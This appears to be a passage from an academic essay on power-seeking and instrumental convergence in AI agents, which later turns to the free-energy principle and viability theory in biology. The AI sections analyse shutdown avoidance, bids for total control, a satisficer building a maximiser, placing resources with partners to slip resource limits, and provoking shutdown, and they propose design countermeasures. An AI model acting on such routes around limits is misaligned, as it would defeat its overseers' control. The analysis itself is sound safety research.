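Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states and always knows which one it is in. Its reward depends only on the state, and it follows an optimal policy. They measure power by how well the agent could do, on average, across many possible goals:

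POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, γ is the discount factor, and the average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. With n such states available, the power is n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

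An older measure, *empowerment*, measures how much an agent's actions influence what it later senses. Turner and colleagues argue that their own measure gives more intuitive answers than empowerment in some situations. They also cite experiments in two-player games, where agents that minimised a human player's empowerment became adversaries and agents that maximised it became helpful. An agent can therefore protect other people's power in this sense. The entropy bonus that kept simulated walkers away from a cliff is related to both measures.

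The theorem compares goals by swapping rewards between states. In the video game Pac-Man, suppose going left leads to death by a ghost and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them, and one of the fruits does in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version: if one option leads to at least a copy of everything another leads to, then, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many of the swapped goals favour the first option as favour the second. It follows that most goals favour avoiding shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Keeping options open can also be harmless, as when a robot crossing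 a room avoids breaking a vase, which most goals would favour because breaking it would remove possible futures.

A goal of staying within limits fits the theorem's assumptions if the world is finite and the reward is 1 inside K and 0 outside. Many of the comparisons then end in ties. Suppose a robot can end up in any of ten final states, one of which is being switched off. If K contains one of the ten, picked at random, there is a 90% chance that the robot has to stay on to reach it. If K contains nine, picked at random, there is only a 10% chance that the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the other 90% of cases, shutdown is acceptable and the robot loses nothing by it. The theorem still holds, since shutdown is never the only acceptable outcome. A designer who wants the robot to accept shutdown can also include that state in K deliberately instead of picking K at random.

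*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that don't maximise. The decision rule only has to be *retargetable*, which means roughly that whenever a goal leads the agent to choose from the smaller set of outcomes, swapping the values of some outcomes makes it choose from the larger set instead. Satisficers, quantilizers and agents that minimise their utility can all meet this condition. In the Pac-Man example, the satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

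| Agent | Assignments where survival is likelier than death | Where death is likelier | Equal | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Picks at random, ignoring values | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

In the last row, an agent that ignores its goal survives as often, on average, as the other two, because two of the three outcomes involve being alive. The result therefore implies little about motives. The extension shows that satisficing alone doesn't remove the tendency, but not that a satisficer would give up anything to survive. In the four tied cases death is good enough, so a satisficer that broke ties in favour of shutdown would accept it in all four.

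A rule that always picks the same outcome isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent designed to accept shutdown whatever its other goals are. Turner and Tadepalli expect retargetability to become more important as learning algorithms improve. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the reward couldn't send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores better can be sent to any room it can find. If Turner and Tadepalli are right, a weak agent's failure to resist shutdown is poor evidence about how a stronger one would behave.

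### Objections to the general thesis

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. For example, money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

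Thorstad also objects to counting goals. An agent acts on the goal it has, regardless of what it would have done if the rewards were swapped. The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most goals would then favour entering Dreamland. If agents really would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. I see no good reply to this for someone who relies on the count alone.

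 Dreamland doesn't help with an agent whose limits hold only while it is working, though, because none of the states there would satisfy them.

To support the claim that capable systems would understand their instructions better than the classic examples assume, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise the harm, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do. The model gives up nothing by refusing in a hypothetical conversation, and its training may have shaped what it writes more than how it would act.

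In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow works out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would choose. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, but over a series of choices it tends to keep its options open. For example, if the agent can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others later, today's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being the one it wants most, so it usually waits.

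But an agent that tends to keep its options open may still risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it lives, it faces the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin by playing, so an agent equally likely to favour any plan would probably play. Gallow does find that agents tend to preserve their present desires, which could lead an agent to resist new limits. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their desires.

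These objections are strong against predictions about agents with unknown goals. They matter less for an agent that keeps limits, because its designer knows what K contains. If K requires the agent to be alive, the agent will refuse to play Russian roulette, whatever most other goals would favour.

Tarsney defends a modest version of the general thesis. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. A destroyed agent has only one future, and a surviving agent could usually get much the same future by doing nothing, so survival almost never narrows its range. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose a wider range than a narrower one contained in it. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict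 all of these choices.

The proof compares two kinds of power. With ten possible outcomes, the first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent satisfied by any of nine outcomes is certain to get one of them with the first power, but has only an 11/12 chance with the second. An agent satisfied by just one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it with the first power and a 1/4 chance with the second.

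An agent with generous limits is of the first, easily pleased kind. It mainly wants protection from a few bad outcomes and has little to gain beyond that. Suppose it already has a 99.9% chance of staying within its limits, and a bid for total control would guarantee that it does so if the bid worked but cause a breach if it failed. The bid improves the agent's chances only if it is more than 99.9% likely to work. If the agent's chance without the bid were 50%, any bid more than 50% likely to work would be worth making. Limits that are easy to keep therefore discourage risky bids for power, but they don't deter an agent so capable that its bids carry almost no risk. Tarsney likewise concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

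### How large a reserve is enough

Suppose an agent's reserve gains one unit per step with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, and the agent fails if the reserve reaches zero. Let r be the chance that the reserve ever falls one unit below its present level. This can happen through an immediate loss, or through a gain followed later by a fall of two units, so

r = 0.4 + 0.6r².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the right one because the reserve tends to grow. For an agent that starts with a reserve of R to fail, the reserve has to fall by one unit R times, so the agent's chance of ever failing is (2/3)ᴿ.

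| Starting reserve | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 12 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

An agent that maximises its chance of survival always has a reason to seek another unit, because each one cuts the remaining risk by a third. An agent that needs only a 99% chance can stop seeking extra units before it starts once it has 12. The calculation assumes that it keeps everything it gains afterwards, so its reserve then grows by an average of 0.2 units per step, or about 200 over 1,000 steps. If it also reapplied the 99% standard at every step, it would seek more units whenever its reserve dropped to 11.

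Now suppose the designer caps the reserve at N, so that the agent loses anything it gains beyond that. Failure is certain because a run of N losses will eventually occur, but how long it takes depends on the cap. Let Tₖ be the average number of steps the reserve takes to fall from k to k − 1. At the cap, the reserve stays at N until the first loss, so T_N = 1/0.4 = 2.5. Below the cap, Tₖ = 2.5 + 1.5Tₖ₊₁. The sum of T₁ through T_N is the average time to failure from a full reserve.

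| Cap | Average steps until failure |
|---|---|
| 5 | 74 |
| 10 | 800 |
| 20 | About 50,000 |
| 30 | About 2.9 million |

The agent needs a cap of 22 for a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 steps, and a cap of 28 for the same chance of lasting 10,000. A modest cap therefore lets the agent operate for a long time but not forever, so a designer who caps resources also has to set a finite horizon.

### What makes the pressure fade

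If disturbances have a known worst case that the agent can always counteract, extra resources eventually stop helping. Limiting the size of each loss isn't enough. In the example, the agent loses at most one unit per step, but the losses can continue for any length of time. If the agent can instead always gain one unit per step by working, and no disturbance takes more than one, a reserve of one unit lasts forever and a second adds nothing. Extra resources also don't help a cart at rest whose engine can already overcome the strongest gust. However, the agent may not trust the bound, and then it again has a reason to prepare for something worse.

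With a probability threshold, the agent no longer needs certainty, but it still has to estimate the odds. If the chance of a gain is 0.55 instead of 0.6, a 99% chance of surviving forever requires a reserve of 23 units instead of 12. At 0.51 it requires 116, and at 0.5 no reserve is enough. An agent that assigns a 2% chance to the odds being 0.5 or worse therefore can't reach 99%, however much it gathers. If its fallback is to get as close to 99% as possible, it behaves like a maximiser. The designer needs to give it a different fallback, such as stopping and asking for help, and to limit the resources it may use to make sure it has met the threshold.

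*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. This matters when a goal has a threshold. Twelve units already meet the goal of at least a 99% chance of survival. A thirteenth makes survival more probable, but it is unclear whether it promotes that goal.

A threshold also permits plans that it doesn't require. A common objection to satisficing agents is that a satisficer may build a maximiser, since a plan to create a powerful agent devoted to keeping the limits would easily pass a 99% test. Omohundro raises a similar possibility in the talk, suggesting that a system averse to changing itself might build proxy agents to get round the aversion. However, the threshold gives the satisficer no reason to prefer this plan. An agent that follows Aubin's inertia principle keeps its current action until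 the limits require a change, so it wouldn't start building a maximiser before then. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when the ordinary plans no longer pass and building a maximiser may be the easiest one that does. A threshold therefore has to be combined with limits that rule out building a maximiser.

A finite horizon limits how much of a reserve even a maximiser can use. Over 100 steps the reserve can fall by at most 100 units, so 101 units make failure impossible and a 102nd is useless. A finite horizon also leaves less time for an investment in power to become useful. But it gives the agent no reason to leave anything behind. A fishery manager with a ten-year horizon could empty the sea in the tenth year. The designer can prevent this by requiring the final fish stocks to be in the viability kernel. A successor can then keep the stocks within limits, so the manager's job can still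 end after ten years. An agent that has to be certain it met its goal might also keep gathering evidence after the deadline, so its permission to act has to end when its task does.

If an agent's goal includes upper limits on its resources and influence, hoarding breaches them. Such limits are the most direct way to address a satisficer that builds a maximiser or gathers resources to be sure of meeting its goal, but only if they count whatever the agent controls through others. Otherwise the agent can stay within them by placing resources with a partner or handing work to an agent it has created. Influence is much harder to measure than money. In an example of Tarsney's, friends ordering pizza are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them proposed. Each has absolute power over the pizza without owning anything that a limit on resources would count. An AI system whose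 users always follow its advice would be in a similar position.

The last source of pressure is any limit that depends on the agent's own survival. Removing "stay switched on" from K isn't enough if the agent has to be running to keep the other limits. The designer can instead make shutdown a target and require the agent to stay within K only until then, as in the viability kernel with a target. Shutdown then counts as success, but an agent about to break a limit could also succeed by provoking people into switching it off first.

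To prevent this, the designer could accept only shutdowns that leave the system safe without control, such as one where the cart is at rest with its wheels locked. The agent would then have a reason to delay shutdown until it reached such a state. A short delay is sensible for a crane holding a heavy load, but dangerous if people are switching the agent off because they no longer trust its judgement. In that case, they must be able to stop it in any state, so they need a separate device, such as an automatic wheel lock, to make stopping safe.

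## Judging whether a system that persists has such a goal

The designer of a cart's controller knows which limits the cart is supposed to stay within, but a biologist watching a bacterium has to infer any such limits from its behaviour. The bacterium's survival is weak evidence of a goal, because a stone has no goal and usually lasts longer.

The best-known attempt to derive something like a goal from persistence is the *free-energy principle* of the British neuroscientist Karl Friston. Biologists often ask what things must do to exist. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues instead start from things that exist and work out what they must then do.

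### From persistence to apparent inference

The argument begins with a system that changes partly at random:

x′ = f(x) + ω,

where f(x) is the average velocity in state x and ω is a rapid random fluctuation. If the system keeps its recognisable form for some time, Friston and colleagues take this to mean that the probability of finding it in each state stays the same over that time. They call this unchanging distribution, p(x), the *steady-state density*.

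The *surprise* of a state x is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the state's probability. This is a technical term and implies no feelings. A state with a probability of 50% has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of about 4.6. An organism's *characteristic states* are those with high probability and therefore low surprise. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* describes them as the states typical of a kind of creature, such as a core temperature near 37 °C in a human.

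Random fluctuations alone would spread the system over more and more states. If the distribution stays the same, the velocity f must counteract this spreading. Apart from a correction term, f has one part that moves the system towards less surprising states and another that moves it among equally surprising ones. A system that drifts into improbable states therefore tends to return to more probable ones.

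The next step separates the system from its surroundings. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that stands between internal and external states. It consists of sensory states, which internal states don't influence directly, and active states, which external states don't influence directly. Once an observer knows the blanket's state, learning the internal state gives no further information about the external one:

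p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket).

Each state of the blanket then corresponds to an average internal state and a distribution of external states, so one can pair the two. In a mercury thermometer, for example, the glass is the blanket. Each glass temperature goes with an average mercury level and a range of probable air temperatures, so an observer can read the mercury level as an estimate of the air temperature. Friston claims that, in this sense, the internal states of anything with a blanket look as if they infer what is outside.

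*Free energy* combines the two steps. It equals the surprise of the blanket and internal states plus a penalty for any mismatch between the estimate and the true distribution of external states. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is at least as large as surprise. A system that lowers its free energy can look as if it is improving its estimates and keeping itself in its characteristic states.

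### Where a system usually is

A single random process shows how characteristic states differ from a constraint set:

dx = −x dt + dW.

Here dW is random noise whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The process is like the motion of a bead on a spring, constantly knocked about by air molecules. The steady-state density of x is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/2, so the surprise at x is x² + 0.57. The velocity −x always points towards lower surprise. The process also returns to a small region from any starting point, as Flint's definition of an optimising system requires.

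It spends 95% of its time within about ±1.39. Yet it eventually leaves every bounded band, because its chance of being pushed out within the next unit of time never falls below a fixed positive level. If it starts at 0, the average time until it first leaves the band from −a to a is

2 ∫₀ᵃ e^(x²) (∫₀ˣ e^(−y²) dy) dx.

| Band | Share of time inside | Average time until it first leaves |
|---|---|---|
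| ±1.39 | 95% | 4.2 |
| ±2 | 99.5% | 27 |
| ±3 | 99.998% | About 2,560 |
| ±4 | 99.999998% | About 2 million |

The share of time spent inside the band is the more useful figure if leaving does no harm, but if leaving is fatal, only the time until the first exit matters. A creature that followed this process and died at ±1.39 would last about four units of time on average, even though the process spends 95% of its time within those limits. It would also have no steady state while alive. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) makes the related point that an organism dies while its state is still changing, long before its body reaches the temperature of its surroundings.

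The free-energy principle thus describes where a system usually is, while viability theory concerns whether it can stay within its limits forever. This process cannot, although it has about a 99% chance of staying in the ±3 band for 25 units of time. A system can also be viable without having characteristic states. For example, a cart at rest between its walls, with no wind, stays wherever it is.

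### The dark room and the bead on a spring

One objection to the idea that organisms keep surprise low is that they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a version of this objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must do more than reduce surprise.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on a model of the particular creature. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that evolution and learning give an agent expectations, such as having enough sugar and water, so most agents would find confinement in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat, unlike a human, might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

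This answers the objection, but it changes what p(x) means. In the original argument, p(x) is how often the system is in each state. A prisoner who has spent ten years in a dark cell is in a very common state by that measure. Calling the cell surprising requires a distribution that represents what suits a human, and the mathematics of steady states doesn't supply one. The original p(x) can't serve as a standard that a system might fall short of for its whole life, because it describes whatever the system actually does.

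Critics also object that the principle fits any stable object, such as the bead. Friston and colleagues largely accept this. They call the principle almost tautological and say that, as mathematics, it can't be refuted by experiment. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to calculate a particular ball's path but not to learn how to throw one. On their account, researchers have a testable theory only once they specify a model for a particular system.

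They also point out that the mathematics so far covers both orderly and disorderly steady states, and that they narrow it to orderly ones when they turn to biology. This restriction doesn't exclude the bead. With a spring a hundred times as stiff, the bead would stay within ±0.14 for 95% of the time. That steady state is much more orderly, but the stiffer spring doesn't make the bead any more purposeful.

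### Whether the mathematics applies to living things

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) presents a heuristic proof that life is inevitable in any random system with a Markov blanket and well-behaved long-run statistics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) checked the argument step by step in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* and found several gaps.

One problem is how the blanket is defined. The 2013 paper defined it by which variables directly influence which, while later papers defined it by conditional independence. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other. Suppose a large hall warms or cools two small rooms, which don't exchange heat with each other and are too small to affect the hall. The hall is a blanket between the rooms by the first definition. But if one room is unusually warm for the hall's current temperature, the hall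 was probably warmer a little earlier, so the other room is probably warm too. Knowing the hall's present temperature therefore doesn't make the rooms' temperatures independent, so the hall isn't a blanket by the second definition.

Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the step that rewrites a system's motion in terms of free energy. They concluded that Friston had not sufficiently justified interpreting this motion as inference. Their criticism applies to the stronger claim that agents that minimise free energy emerge from any system with a Markov blanket. It doesn't apply to models that assume such an agent from the start.

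In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied that some of the observations were correct but none undermined the principle. They restricted the principle to systems that satisfy both conditions because few of the systems' variables influence one another directly. They also said that the inference belongs to the average internal state for each blanket state, which the 2013 paper had failed to specify. Narrowing the argument in this way repairs it, but leaves the question of how many real systems it still covers.

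Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the principle's requirements in linear systems with weak connections, where they could calculate everything exactly. The requirements held only for a very narrow range of parameters. Systems that met them needed a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things.

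Aguilera and colleagues found a second problem, which affects even systems that qualify. The argument equates the average velocity of all the states that share a blanket state with the change in the average state. The two generally differ, because the first ignores the system's history. They compare this to saying that a population's behaviour maximises its number of descendants on average, which reveals little about what one animal will do next.

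Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted that the critics' derivations were largely correct but denied that they were fatal to the principle. The paper conjectured that a version based on the probabilities of whole paths, instead of states, would restore the principle's explanatory power. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports that the debate has led to explicit acknowledgement that the steady-state version covers only a rather particular class of objects, which interact sparsely or weakly with their surroundings. It argues that using paths resolves several of the objections.

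Replacing the steady state with highly probable paths makes it harder to infer a goal from the principle. The steady state made the characteristic states a fixed region, but a highly probable path may lead anywhere, including to the system's death.

Researchers are still testing the steady-state version. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (October 2026) examines the blanket condition in a simulation of two reacting chemicals that form spots that grow and divide. For the principle to apply, the simulation must have a blanket, a smooth relation between average internal and external states, and a steady state over all of its about two million variables at once. Another 2026 paper, *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, suggests that the principle might be best understood as a study of survival, in which inference and learning arise incidentally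 because environments are complicated.

A philosophical objection remains even if the mathematics works. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that the literature confuses two kinds of blanket, one a tool for analysing a statistical model and the other a real boundary in the world. For example, *Multiscale integration* calls the blanket an "existential boundary" and says that a cell's blanket is its membrane, whereas *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* treats it as a set of variables that researchers use to stipulate what belongs to a system.

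Friston, Da Costa and Parr also describe the blanket as a stipulated definition of a thing. That position is consistent, but a boundary the modeller has stipulated can't be evidence that the system maintains itself as a separate individual.

### Systems that have to act to survive

*Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) starts from the observation that a bacterium can fail to reach sugar, but it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit. A purposeful system needs a standard that it can fall short of. Designers and users supply that standard for a coffee machine, while Barandiaran and Egbert derive the standard for an organism from what it needs to keep existing.

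They illustrate this with a very simple cell. It contains an amount A of chemicals that make more of themselves from food, which has concentration F. The chemicals also decay:

A′ = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A.

If F stays at 1.4, a cell with A above about 1.76 settles at 7.57 and survives, while a cell with less decays to zero. If F stays below about 1.09, every cell dies. The cell's own chemistry in a given environment therefore sets the limit, and nobody has to choose it.

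A cell with A = 1.5 and F = 1.4 is still alive but will die if the food stays the same. Barandiaran and Egbert call such states *precarious*. An immediate rise in F to just over 1.56 would save this cell. Their *normative field* gives the smallest change that would save the cell from each precarious state. Behaviour follows the norm if it changes the food supply in the same direction as the field.

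A precarious state is *adaptive* if the cell can swim to enough food in time and *futile* if it can't. The viability kernel roughly corresponds to the adaptive states plus the states where the cell survives without doing anything.

In one simulation, three cells swam partly at random and tended to move towards food. One was moving the right way when it died, but too slowly. Another twice moved the wrong way and survived. Survival alone is therefore a poor test of purpose, because it doesn't show whether a cell behaved well. In later work on malfunction, Barandiaran distinguishes traits that work in the right direction but too slowly, traits that work in the wrong direction, and traits that have no effect.

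Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge an important weakness in the simulated cells, which respond to the food around them but not to their own reserves, and so follow the norm blindly. In this model, more food happens to be always better. A stricter test would require the behaviour to depend on how close the system is to its limits. This resembles Ezequiel Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity, which they quote. When an adaptive system is close enough to its boundary, it can distinguish approaching the boundary from receding, and it acts so that it doesn't reach the boundary while moving outward.

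Applying such a test requires knowing which states lead to death. McShaffrey and Beer, who trace this approach to Ashby's essential variables, developed a way to map these states for systems whose differential equations leave no choice open. They find the points on the boundary where the velocity is tangent to it, and keep those from which the system survives. They then follow the trajectories backwards from these points to get a surface that separates the states that lead to death from those that don't. The invariance kernel for the cart without an engine gets its curved edge in much the same way, from the states in which the cart will coast to a stop exactly at the wall.

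The method also covers several organisms at once. If two cells depend on each other, the death of one may leave the other unable to survive. McShaffrey and Beer's examples include a chemical network and a moving cell with the same physiology, so one can compare which states are survivable with and without behaviour. Their map shows what behaviour achieves, but not whether the behaviour responds to the danger.

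Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo reject talk of norms here altogether. They draw on Wittgenstein to argue that attributing norms to agents outside any society is deeply paradoxical, and that dispositions often explain living processes better. Barandiaran and Egbert already accept part of this, since they say the normative field has no causal effect on the cell. The cell's receptors explain why it swims as it does. The field only measures whether swimming that way helps, and a more neutral name for it would work equally well.

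### A kernel and a choice

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, builds the viability kernel into the definition of an agent. The title refers to six processes, such as repair and budgeting, that Tsiokos thinks give rise to stable objects. An agent has to meet three conditions:

- Its viability kernel is not empty, so it can maintain itself within its resources.
- A simplified description of it remains stable while the details underneath change.
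- Its available actions make a difference to the outside world.

Tsiokos measures the last condition by empowerment, in bits. A system that can reliably choose between two outcomes has one bit. If it has only one possible action, it has zero, however much it moves around. A modeller can also mistakenly credit a system with influence it doesn't have. In one test, an outside clock determined what happened next, and treating the clock as the system's own choice gave one bit, while the correct model gave zero.

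The other tests use a small simulated world in which an agent moves round a ring, suffers damage and spends a budget on repairs. The kernel contained 64 states when repair was available and none when it wasn't. In another comparison, making the effect of a move depend on when the agent made it raised the agent's two-step empowerment from 1.12 to 1.66 bits but left the kernel the same size, so existence and influence can vary separately.

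The stability condition is less convincing. It can favour a system that can't maintain itself, since the version without repair got a perfect score and the full version didn't. As Tsiokos says, the score depends on the chosen description, time span and behaviour. The definition also leaves out goals, and Tsiokos claims no theory of them. A system may have a large kernel and many effective actions and still take actions that move it out of the kernel.

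### A stone, a flame, a bacterium and a thermostat

The three approaches give different verdicts on familiar cases.

| System | Free-energy principle | Barandiaran and Egbert | Tsiokos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Fits | No: it needs to do nothing to persist | No: it has no choice of actions |
| Flame | Doubtful | Partly: it has limits of its own but doesn't regulate itself | No: it has no choice of actions |
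| Bacterium | Doubtful in the steady-state version | Yes | Yes, if the test allows some risk of death |
| Thermostat | Fits | No: its limits come from a designer | Yes, if switching the heater counts as a choice |

The stone fits the free-energy principle because Friston, Da Costa and Parr allow a blanket with no active or sensory states. It may fit the steady-state version better than the bacterium does, because a bacterium exchanges matter with its surroundings, grows and divides.

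The flame is the hardest case for Barandiaran and Egbert. A candle flame sustains itself by melting the wax it burns, and it goes out if the wax or oxygen runs low. It therefore has precarious states, as a cell does. A wildfire even spreads towards dry wood, which keeps it burning. A fire doesn't respond to its own condition by searching harder for fuel when it is burning low, but the simulated cells don't respond to theirs either. Excluding the fire therefore requires the stricter test, or the further conditions that Barandiaran and Egbert place on agents, such as being a distinct individual.

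The bacterium passes Tsiokos's test only if the test is relaxed to allow some risk of death. Tsiokos uses a worst-case kernel, which is empty for a real bacterium because every action carries some risk. Tsiokos notes that other applications may need a version that tolerates risk.

The thermostat's empowerment, or potential influence over the room, depends on what the modeller counts as an action. If the heater's switch counts as a free choice, the thermostat can have up to one bit of influence. If its fixed rule counts as part of the dynamics, it has only one possible course of action and no influence. The same is true of a bacterium with a fixed rule for swimming, so empowerment alone doesn't distinguish the bacterium from the thermostat.

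An experiment can separate them more clearly. If someone turns the thermostat's dial from 20 °C to 15 °C, the heater starts keeping the room at 15 °C, which is good evidence that the thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature within a limit. But the thermostat would last just as long at either setting, so the goal serves whoever turned the dial. An experimenter could give the bacterium a chemical that it senses as sugar but can't digest. If it keeps swimming towards the chemical as its reserves run out, its behaviour follows a signal that usually goes with survival. If it changes course, its behaviour depends on its need for food. According to Barandiaran and Egbert, experiments have found many species of bacteria whose swimming depends on their metabolism.
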